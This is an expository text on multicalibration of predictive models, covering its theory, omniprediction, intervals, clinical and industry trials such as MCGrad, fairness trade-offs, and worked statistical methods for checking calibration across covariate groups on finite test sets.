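Multicalibration needs far more data when there are many classes. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), predicting $d$ averages at once with error $\varepsilon$ requires about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ cases. A forecast for ten classes has nine free probabilities, so by this rate, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

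In response, Gopalan and colleagues proposed low-degree multicalibration, which avoids checking every possible forecast. It restricts $w$ in the general condition $E[c(X)\,w(f(X))\,R] = 0$, where $R$ is the residual, to polynomials of limited degree in the prediction.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to ten classes in steps of 10%. It can make 92,378 different forecasts, and full multicalibration requires calibration for each of them within each group. If the weight $w$ may be only a constant or one of the ten probabilities, there are 11 weights for each of the ten residuals, or 110 averages per group. Checking these averages is enough to detect predictions that are too extreme within a group, but not errors that cancel in all 110. Gopalan and colleagues show that many of the useful properties of multicalibration already hold at low degrees.

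### Good decisions for many users

A multicalibrated model is useful even when the developer doesn't know how its users weigh different errors. Suppose a user considers ignoring the predictions and following a simple rule, such as treating only the patients with the blood marker. The rule divides patients with a prediction of $s$ into those it treats and those it doesn't. If the model is calibrated in both groups, a share $s$ of each has the disease, so the best action for a risk of $s$ does at least as well in each group as the rule's action. Across all predictions, a user who acts on the model therefore does at least as well as one who follows the rule.

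This works however bad each kind of error is, and for any rule whose groups are in $\mathcal{C}$. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, who discovered the connection in 2022, call such a model an omnipredictor. The original cancer model isn't one, because when the errors were equally bad, acting on it led to an average loss of 0.40 per patient, compared with 0.10 for the rule based on the marker. After the two updates, acting on the model also gives an average loss of 0.10. The guarantee doesn't cover rules whose groups aren't in $\mathcal{C}$, such as one that uses a genetic test.

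Multicalibration is a stronger condition than necessary if the only aim is good decisions. Noarov and Roth describe ways to achieve omniprediction directly that need only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases.

### When the population changes

Calibration given the prediction can fail when the mix of cases changes, but multicalibration protects against changes in the mix of the groups in $\mathcal{C}$. Let $w(x)$ again be how many times more common cases with covariates $x$ become, and suppose it is a weighted sum of group memberships, $w(x) = \sum_j a_j 1[x \in S_j]$. Perfect multicalibration means that $E[1[X \in S_j]\,(Q(X) - s) \mid f(X) = s] = 0$ for every group, so

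$$E[w(X)\,(Q(X) - s) \mid f(X) = s] = 0.$$

The event therefore still happens in a share $s$ of the cases with prediction $s$. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) developed this idea and called it "universal adaptability" because the developer doesn't have to know the new population in advance.

In the two-town example, the forecasts after the fourth update are calibrated in each town, but the forecast for town A is always 50%. They stay calibrated if most of the users move to A. But if the wind blows from the east on 80% of days instead of half, it will rain in A on 56% of days, and the 50% forecast will be too low.

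### Quantiles, variances and intervals

Similar algorithms work for some properties of a numerical outcome but not others. In *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), Noarov and Roth proved that, under mild conditions, one can multicalibrate a single continuous property exactly when it is elicitable. A property is elicitable if there is a penalty that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by stating the property correctly. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. For the 90% quantile, a penalty proportional to the size of the error works if it weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates.

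The variance isn't elicitable, and even correct variances can fail the check, as the ideal forecaster's did in the four-forecaster simulation. One can instead calibrate in two levels, first the mean and then the variance around it. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, properties that need two levels require about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cases, and those that need three require about $\varepsilon^{-5}$.

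For prediction intervals, the natural goal is the right coverage in every group. If the groups don't overlap, we can run conformal prediction separately in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, solved the problem for overlapping groups. Suppose the groups are everyone, people over 60, and diabetics. Their method fits a limit on the size of the model's errors of the form

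$$a + b \cdot [\text{over 60}] + c \cdot [\text{diabetic}],$$

using quantile regression. Just as logistic regression balances the errors for each covariate in the model, quantile regression at the 95% level puts the limit above about 95% of the errors in each group. To make the guarantee hold for any sample size, the method includes the new patient in the fit with a trial outcome, and keeps in the interval every outcome whose error stays within the limit.

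Coverage is then at least 95% in each group, without assumptions about how the outcomes depend on the covariates. If the errors vary continuously, coverage exceeds 95% by at most $d/((n+1)p)$, where $d$ is the number of terms and $p$ is the group's share of the population. With 1,000 calibration cases and three terms, that is 3 percentage points for a group with 10% of the population. The impossibility results don't rule out this guarantee because the groups are few and chosen beforehand.

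This is the interval version of multiaccuracy, because it doesn't condition on the interval. Coverage could still be too high among diabetics with wide intervals and too low among those with narrow ones. Stronger methods also condition on the stated limit. Lu and colleagues list them among the applications of multicalibration.

### Trials on clinical risk scores

In the largest medical trial, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted the algorithm to two widely used formulas, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease (1.02 million patients) and FRAX for bone fractures (1.12 million patients). They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 members in each. They fitted the corrections to 70% of the patients and tested them on the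 other 30%.

Both formulas were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. The gap between the average prediction and the average outcome varied from group to group, and the corrections reduced the variance of that gap by 98.8% for cardiovascular disease and 94.3% for fractures. These figures concern group averages, so multiaccuracy might have achieved much the same. The conditions were also favourable, because the groups were very large and the formulas were old ones that other researchers had developed on different populations. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, notes that all the patients came from one health provider, Clalit in Israel, so the trial doesn't show whether the corrected formulas would work elsewhere.

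### When ordinary training is enough

A model may need no correction if it was trained on the same population it will be used on. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For models that were already well calibrated overall, the algorithms hardly helped on four of the five tabular datasets. On the fifth, a mortgage dataset, they reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07.

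These are the results for MEPS, a survey of medical visits. Each figure is the largest calibration error in any group, measured with a smoothed version of ECE:

| Model | As trained | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
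| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The original algorithm seems to fix the last three models, but it gives the same result for all six. This is probably because Hansen and colleagues' search for the best settings gave all the training data to the algorithm, so the original model played no part. The resulting predictor was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the neural network as trained. Only about 17% of the people in this dataset have the outcome, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time.

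The algorithms did better on text and images, where there were more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that detects cancer in tissue images. But on online comments it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, reduced it to 0.032.

Theory partly explains why ordinary training can be enough. If some cell with a share $\beta$ of the cases is off by $\delta$, correcting it would reduce the squared error by $\beta\delta^2$. A network can't have such a cell if it is large enough to represent the correction and training has already brought its error close to the minimum. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. Hansen and colleagues caution that the proofs assume an idealized training procedure.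 The argument also concerns error on the whole population, not on the training data.

### Multicalibration at Meta

The largest deployment so far is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of groups with a list of covariates. The method corrects the model with small decision trees that take the covariates and the model's prediction as inputs. Because the corrections change the predictions, it repeats the process with the new ones. It stops when the log loss on held-out data no longer improves, so it may make no corrections.

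They compared it with other methods on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, starting from a logistic regression each time. The table gives the average reduction in the multicalibration error, which is the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group:

| Method | In groups formed from all the covariates | In a short list of protected groups |
|---|---|---|
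| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Trees that use the protected groups | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The second and third methods were given the short list, and they helped the groups on it far more than other groups. MCGrad was given only the covariates and did well on both measures. It also reduced log loss by 10% on average. Part of that reduction must be because boosted trees are often a better model than logistic regression.

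Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad in production on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. In live comparisons, 24 did significantly better with MCGrad, and Meta adopted those versions. On a second platform, log loss improved for 89% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%, and ECE improved for 86%. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80%.

The published production results don't include calibration within groups. On the second platform, the baseline models had no recalibration, so Platt scaling might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE. The comparison on the first platform is more informative, because a gain over Platt scaling suggests that the covariates contained information the models had missed.

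### Somebody has to choose the groups

No list can include every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect model fails for some group, such as the cases it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on those cases would amount to requiring perfect predictions. Someone therefore has to judge which groups matter, and Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggle to do so. Choosing covariates instead of groups is easier, but it still requires deciding which ones matter.

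Multicalibration also can't make up for missing data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if the records lack the attributes that identify the reliable borrowers in a poor neighbourhood, the guarantee means little for those borrowers.

### The conflict with equal error rates

A risk score that is calibrated in each group generally can't also make equally large errors in every group, as some people want it to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016 for a requirement called balance. Balance means that the average score among people for whom the event happens is the same in every group, and likewise among people for whom it doesn't.

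The proof is short. In a group where the event happens to a share $b$, let $m_1$ be the average score of those for whom it happens and $m_0$ the average score of the others. If the scores are calibrated, the average score equals $b$:

$$b = b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b\,(1 - m_1 + m_0) = m_0.$$

If two groups have the same $m_1$ and $m_0$, this equation gives them the same $b$, unless prediction is perfect ($m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$). So when the event is more common in one group than another and nobody can predict it perfectly, we have to give up either calibration or balance. The proof uses only the average score, so even multiaccuracy is incompatible with balance.

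In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts match the frequency of rain in each city. But the mayor of A complains that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about A's dry days than B's, because the forecast chance of rain on those days was 80% in A and 20% in B. Nobody could have known beforehand which days would be dry, and the true probabilities have the same imbalance.

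Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore prefer calibration when the purpose is to inform, such as when a company tells customers their risk of a genetic disease. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and lowering their stated risks to equalize error rates would mislead them. The researchers accept that equal error rates may be appropriate elsewhere, for instance to make up for past discrimination. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) offers a way to combine the two aims by keeping the multicalibrated predictions as estimates of risk and adjusting only the decisions based on them to meet the chosen fairness requirement, even when the groups overlap.

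## How is a calibration check with covariates carried out on a finite test set?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a risk model is right for different kinds of patient at each level of predicted risk. The simplest check uses a table with a row for each group of patients and a column for each level of risk. In each cell, the hospital compares the average prediction with the share of patients who had the event. The main difficulty is that the table has many cells with few patients in each, so some of the differences will be large by chance.

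### The steps of a check

1. Choose the covariates before looking at the outcomes. Include some that the model doesn't use, such as the blood marker in the cancer example.
2. Divide the test cases into two parts, one for exploring and one for confirming. Neither part may contain cases that helped to train or recalibrate the model.
3. In the first part, sort the cases into cells by group and by level of prediction.
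4. In each cell, average the residuals $Y - f(X)$ and calculate a confidence interval for the average.
5. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of cells.
6. Test the cells with the clearest errors again, using only the second part of the data.

The covariates should be limited to information that was available when the model made its prediction. This rules out checking an insurer's prices by how long each contract lasted, because the insurer couldn't have known that when it set the price. Wüthrich (2026) points out in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* that drivers often end a contract after an accident because they replace the car, so a short contract can be partly a consequence of the accident.

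The check should also use the case weights that matter to the user. Wüthrich constructs a portfolio with yearly prices between 800 and 1,200 that are exactly calibrated if every contract counts equally. If each contract instead counts in proportion to its length, as it does in the insurer's finances, customers who pay up to 1,000 a year cost about 42 a year more than their price, and the others cost 25 less.

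For the second step, splitting the data randomly into two parts is fine only if the cases are independent. If one customer appears in several rows, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* recommends keeping those rows in the same part. Otherwise the second part is not a fully independent test of patterns found in the first.

In the fourth step, we should compare each cell's outcomes with its own average prediction, not with the middle of the bin. In the bin from 60% to 70%, one group may have an average prediction of 62% and another 68%. Their event rates should then differ by 6 points even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

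The fifth step can change the conclusion. Suppose a cell holds 400 patients with an average prediction of 30%, and 148 of them, or 37%, have the event. The gap is 7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 11.7. In a table with 200 cells, about ten intervals would exclude zero even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of cells, which here widens the interval to run from −1.8 to 15.8. The gap could then easily be due to chance, and the hospital would need more data to decide.

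### How many cases it takes

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ in a cell where the event happens at a rate of about $p$. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in the cell is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

For a gap of 5 points near a rate of 50%, this gives about 785 cases. The Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number, which is 3.66 for 200 cells. If all cells are equally full, the totals are:

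| Check | Gap to detect | Cases per cell | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 5 points | 785 | 785 |
| 10 levels × 20 groups, no correction | 5 points | 785 | 157,000 |
| 10 levels × 20 groups, Bonferroni | 5 points | 2,029 | 405,700 |
| 10 levels × 20 groups, Bonferroni | 10 points | 507 | 101,400 |
| 5 levels × 4 groups, Bonferroni | 5 points | 1,494 | 29,900 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%. At rates near 10%, about 280 cases are enough for one cell. But real cells aren't equally full, and if only one patient in 1,000 belongs to a cell, a random sample needs about 785,000 patients to fill it. The hospital can avoid this by sampling more patients from rare groups, which doesn't distort the comparison as long as it picks patients at random within each group.

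Testing in two stages also saves data. If the hospital uses the second part to retest only the five worst cells from the first, it has to correct for five tests instead of 200 and needs about 1,170 new cases in each of those cells.

Most test sets are far smaller than the table requires. With 10,000 cases split evenly among 200 cells, each cell holds 50. If the rates are near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model will have an average absolute gap of 5.6 points, and its largest gap will typically be about 20 points. Anyone who used the same data to find the worst cell and measure its gap would therefore report a serious error in a perfectly calibrated model, even though the gap in that cell would average zero on new cases.

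A simulation shows how large the gaps would be by chance if every predicted probability were correct. For each case, we draw an artificial outcome using its predicted probability, then recompute the table. We repeat this 1,000 times and compare the average and largest gaps in the real table with those in the simulated tables.

### What the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can't see

The best-known test of calibration in medicine, which Hosmer and Lemeshow published in 1980, bins cases by the prediction only. It usually has ten bins. If bin $g$ holds $n_g$ cases with an average prediction of $\bar p_g$, and the event happens in $O_g$ of them, the statistic is

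$$H = \sum_g \frac{(O_g - n_g \bar p_g)^2}{n_g\,\bar p_g (1-\bar p_g)}.$$

If the model is calibrated, $H$ on new data approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin, so a large value is evidence of miscalibration. Gatti warns that the conclusion of any check with bins depends heavily on the bin boundaries.

But no choice of prediction bins can reveal errors that cancel among cases with the same prediction. The cancer model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 0.6. The expected and actual numbers of cancers are both 600, so $H$ is zero. $H$ is also zero for the two towns on either side of a mountain range, with 100 days for each town and wind direction. The forecaster says 40% on 200 days, of which 80 are wet, and 60% on the other 200, of which 120 are wet.

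We can use the same formula with cells defined by both town and forecast. In town A, 60 of the 100 days with a 40% forecast are wet instead of the expected 40, which adds 20²/24 = 16.7 to the statistic. The other three cells add the same amount, so the total is 66.7. With four cells, a total above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level.

### Testing many conditions jointly

Another way to avoid separate tests for each cell is to choose a list of weights, such as group memberships, covariates and the prediction itself, and test whether the residual averages to zero under all of them. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* suggests a joint Wald test for this. Let $m$ be the list of $k$ weighted average residuals, and $S$ the estimated covariance matrix of the weighted residuals. The test statistic is

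$$W = n\, m^{\top} S^{-1} m,$$

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom if all the true averages are zero. Dividing by the covariance takes into account that overlapping groups share cases.

Adding weights lets the test cover more kinds of error, but each weight also adds noise. If the whole error lies along a single weight, a test with 200 weights needs about seven times as many cases to detect it as a test of that weight alone.

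The joint test works best when errors are widespread. Suppose all 200 cells in the hospital's table are off by 5 points, with rates near 50%. The joint test has an 80% chance of rejecting the model with about 5,500 cases in total. If just one cell is off by 5 points, it needs about 5,500 cases in that cell, or 1.1 million in total, far more than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would need. The joint test also doesn't identify which groups are affected.

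### Letting a second model choose the weights

Gatti avoids this trade-off by using a single weight and letting a second model choose it. The procedure tests for calibration given the covariates:

1. Divide the data into a learning set, a boosting set and a test set. Fit the model to be tested, $f$, on the learning set only.
2. Fit a benchmark model on the learning and boosting sets together. The benchmark is a sum of small decision trees, each of which reduces the error left by the earlier ones. Stop adding trees before the benchmark begins to fit noise.
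3. For each test case, set the weight $g(X)$ to 1 if the benchmark's prediction is higher than $f(X)$, and to −1 if it is lower. (In the unlikely event of a tie, the weight is 0.01.)
4. Compute $Z = (Y - f(X))\,g(X)$ for each test case. Divide the average of $Z$ by its standard error, and reject the model if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the benchmark has detected real errors in $f$, the residuals tend to be positive where the weight is 1 and negative where it is −1, so $Z$ is positive on average. If $f$ is right for every covariate value, $Z$ is zero on average whatever the weights are, because they don't depend on the test outcomes. A bad benchmark therefore makes the test less likely to detect errors but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

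For the cancer model, a benchmark that had learned the effect of the blood marker would give a weight of 1 to patients with the marker and −1 to those without it. The average of $Z$ would be 0.4, and with only 100 test patients the statistic would be about 14.

Gatti tried the test on 500,000 synthetic Swiss motor insurance policies with eight covariates, such as the driver's age and the car's power. Because the data are synthetic, the true claim frequency of every driver is known, and Gatti could draw new claims 100 times. In one version the learning, boosting and test sets held 60%, 20% and 20% of the policies, and in another 80%, 10% and 10%. The table shows how often three tests rejected some of the models in the first version:

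| Model | Gatti's test with covariates | Gatti's test with predictions only | Earlier test by Delong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim frequencies | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Same frequency for everyone | 100 | 4 | 24 |
| Generalized linear model | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The same after isotonic recalibration | 100 | 46 | 13 |
| Generalized additive model after recalibration | 100 | 32 | 6 |
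| Boosted trees | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The test in the second column gives cases with the same prediction the same weight, so it checks only calibration given the prediction. It almost never rejects the base-rate forecaster, which gives all drivers the same frequency, and it often passes recalibrated models. The test with covariates rejected every model except the true one in all 100 simulations, with either split. The earlier test is also meant to detect errors given the covariates, but it is unsuitable for models that are too coarse because it bins cases by their predictions.

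A larger boosting set gives better weights and a larger test set gives more precision, but both leave fewer cases for training. For the boosted trees, the average statistic fell from 7.2 with the first split to 3.2 with the second, which had a test set half as large. The second model was probably also better because it had more training data.

Gatti argues that the single weight makes this test more powerful than the joint Wald tests, which need many weights to detect many kinds of error. That is plausible, but the simulations didn't include the Wald tests. The simulations also used 50,000 or 100,000 test policies, far more cases than most hospitals could collect.

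With that much data, the test can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter. It therefore makes sense to report the average of $Z$ as well as the verdict. Since the weights are never larger than 1 in size,

$$E[Z] = E[(Q(X) - f(X))\,g(X)] \le E\big[\,|Q(X) - f(X)|\,\big].$$

The average of $Z$ thus estimates a lower bound on the typical distance between the predictions and the true probabilities.

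### Estimating the hidden error with a decision tree

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping loss by splitting the data in half. They use one half to fit a decision tree that divides each prediction bin into regions, then measure the event rate in each region on the other half.

Suppose a bin has $n$ cases and an overall event rate of $c$, and region $j$ of the bin has $n_j$ cases and an event rate of $\mu_j$. The obvious estimate of the bin's grouping loss is $\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\mu_j - c)^2$. This estimate is too high on average for two reasons, each with its own correction.

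The first reason is chance. Even if all regions had the same true rate, their observed rates would differ. For the Brier score, the correction is to subtract

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_j(1-\mu_j)}{n_j - 1} \;-\; \frac{c(1-c)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose a bin has two regions with 30 cases each, and the event happens in 18 cases in one and 24 in the other. The rates are 0.6 and 0.8, each 0.1 from the bin's average of 0.7, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.1² = 0.01. Subtracting the correction, 0.0069 − 0.0036 = 0.0033, removes about a third of the apparent error as noise and leaves 0.0067.

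The second reason is the width of the bin. A bin from 67% to 73% contains cases whose true rates should differ a little, because their predictions do. To correct for this, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within the bin. For a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, this variance is 0.0003 in this bin, but 0.02 in a bin from 50% to 100%. After both corrections, the estimate in the example is about 0.0064, which corresponds to a typical hidden error of 8 percentage points instead of 10.

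In simulations where the true grouping loss was known, the uncorrected estimate was much too high, while the corrected estimate gave a close lower bound if the regions were small enough. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend about 15 bins and about a dozen cases per region. Smaller regions can capture more of the variation, but the correction fails if a region has fewer than two cases.

They also draw the result as a grouping diagram, which is a reliability diagram with an extra point in each bin for each region's event rate. The further apart these points are, the greater the hidden error. Each point has a 95% confidence interval and is grey if the interval contains the bin's overall rate. In the example, the intervals run from about 41% to 77% and from 61% to 92%. Both contain the overall rate of 70%, so both points would be grey. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, the intervals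 would be narrow enough to exclude 70%, and neither point would be grey.

The diagram helps an analyst find out what is wrong, because the analyst can look at the cases in the regions above and below the curve. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this for photographs, the images in these regions seemed to differ in realism and style.

### Plots against one covariate, and comparisons with similar cases

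With a plot, there is no need to choose age groups for a continuous covariate such as age. Kelly and Smyth plot two smooth curves against age, one showing the model's actual error rate and the other the error rate implied by its confidence. They use LOESS, which fits a simple curve to the nearby cases at each point, and add 95% confidence bands. At age 45, the cardiovascular disease model had an actual error rate of about 21% and an implied rate of 24%, so it was underconfident by about 3 points.

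If there are many covariates, one can rank them by the average gap between the curves and plot the worst ones. One can also rank them by the largest gap at any single value, but Kelly and Smyth caution that this is hard to estimate from a small sample. The two rankings can disagree. In the income model, years of education had the largest average gap, but age had the largest gap at a single value, at 23 points compared with 20 for education.

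These plots average over the predictions, so they can miss errors that cancel between high and low predictions at the same age. To check the prediction and the covariate together, Wüthrich suggests drawing a separate calibration curve for each level of the covariate, or a smoothed heat map of the average outcome for each combination of prediction and covariate. A third option is to regress the outcome on both and see whether the covariate still has an effect. Wüthrich describes these methods for contract length, but they work for any covariate.

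When there are too many covariates to plot, we can compare each case with similar ones. In 2022, Luo and colleagues proposed a "local calibration error" based on this idea. If $s_i$ is the confidence in case $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if not, and $k(x, x_i)$ measures similarity to the case $x$ that interests us, the error can be written as

$$\mathrm{LCE}(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,(s_i - a_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}\right|,$$

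where the sums include only cases with about the same confidence as $x$. If every case counts as equally similar, this is the ordinary gap in a confidence bin. If only nearly identical cases count, it is mostly noise. With an effective 50 similar cases and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone typically moves the average by 7 points. The result also depends on how we measure similarity, and for photographs or text there is no obvious way to do it.

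### What to plot for numerical predictions

The usual checks for numerical forecasts, such as a PIT histogram, pool all the cases. Gneiting and Resin follow the prequential principle and leave covariates out. Somebody who does have the covariates can repeat the same checks along each of them:

| Quantity to plot against the covariate | What a good model shows | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
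| Average z-score (error divided by stated uncertainty) | 0 everywhere | Above 0: the predictions are too low |
| 1 divided by the standard deviation of the z-scores | 1 everywhere | 1.5: the stated uncertainties are 50% too large |
| Coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals | 50% and 95% everywhere | 80% for the 95% intervals: they miss four times too often |
| PIT values | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 everywhere | Mostly near 1: the outcomes are higher than forecast |

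The climatological forecaster, who always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, has a flat PIT histogram. But plotting the PIT values against the state $\mu$ shows that half of those at $\mu = 2$ are above 0.92.

Pernot recommends starting with a scatter plot of the z-scores against a covariate, with lines marking the middle 95% of them. The lines should stay roughly level, near −2 and 2 if the errors are normally distributed. For a more exact check, Pernot uses bins with confidence intervals, as with the molecules earlier. With 5,000 cases in 15 equal bins, as in Pernot's artificial examples, each bin holds about 333. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the coverage of 95% intervals and 5 for 50% intervals. For the standard deviation of the z-scores, it is about 8% if the errors are normal, and more if extreme errors are common.

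Smaller bins come closer to the individual case but make these margins wider. Once coverage reaches 100%, it no longer shows how much too wide the intervals are.

For molecular graphs or images, there may be no single covariate to plot against. Pernot suggests using the predicted value or a variable from inside the model instead, but warns that a plot against the predicted value can be misleading. For example, if both small and large molecules have high predicted energies, the plot mixes them and their errors may cancel.

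### When the check finds nothing

If a test doesn't reject a model, the model may be well calibrated or the test may be weak. In a cell with 100 cases and a rate near 50%, a test has only a 17% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 percentage points. Adding covariates can lower that chance further if it splits the same data into smaller cells. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* points out that a model may make poor use of the covariates even when no weight on a chosen list shows an error.

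A 95% confidence interval for the calibration gap is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. If a cell has 100 cases and an outcome rate near 50%, the interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate, so it clearly doesn't prove that the model is right. We can conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 points only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. If the true gap is zero, a cell with the same outcome rate needs about 1,050 cases to have an 80% chance of meeting this condition.
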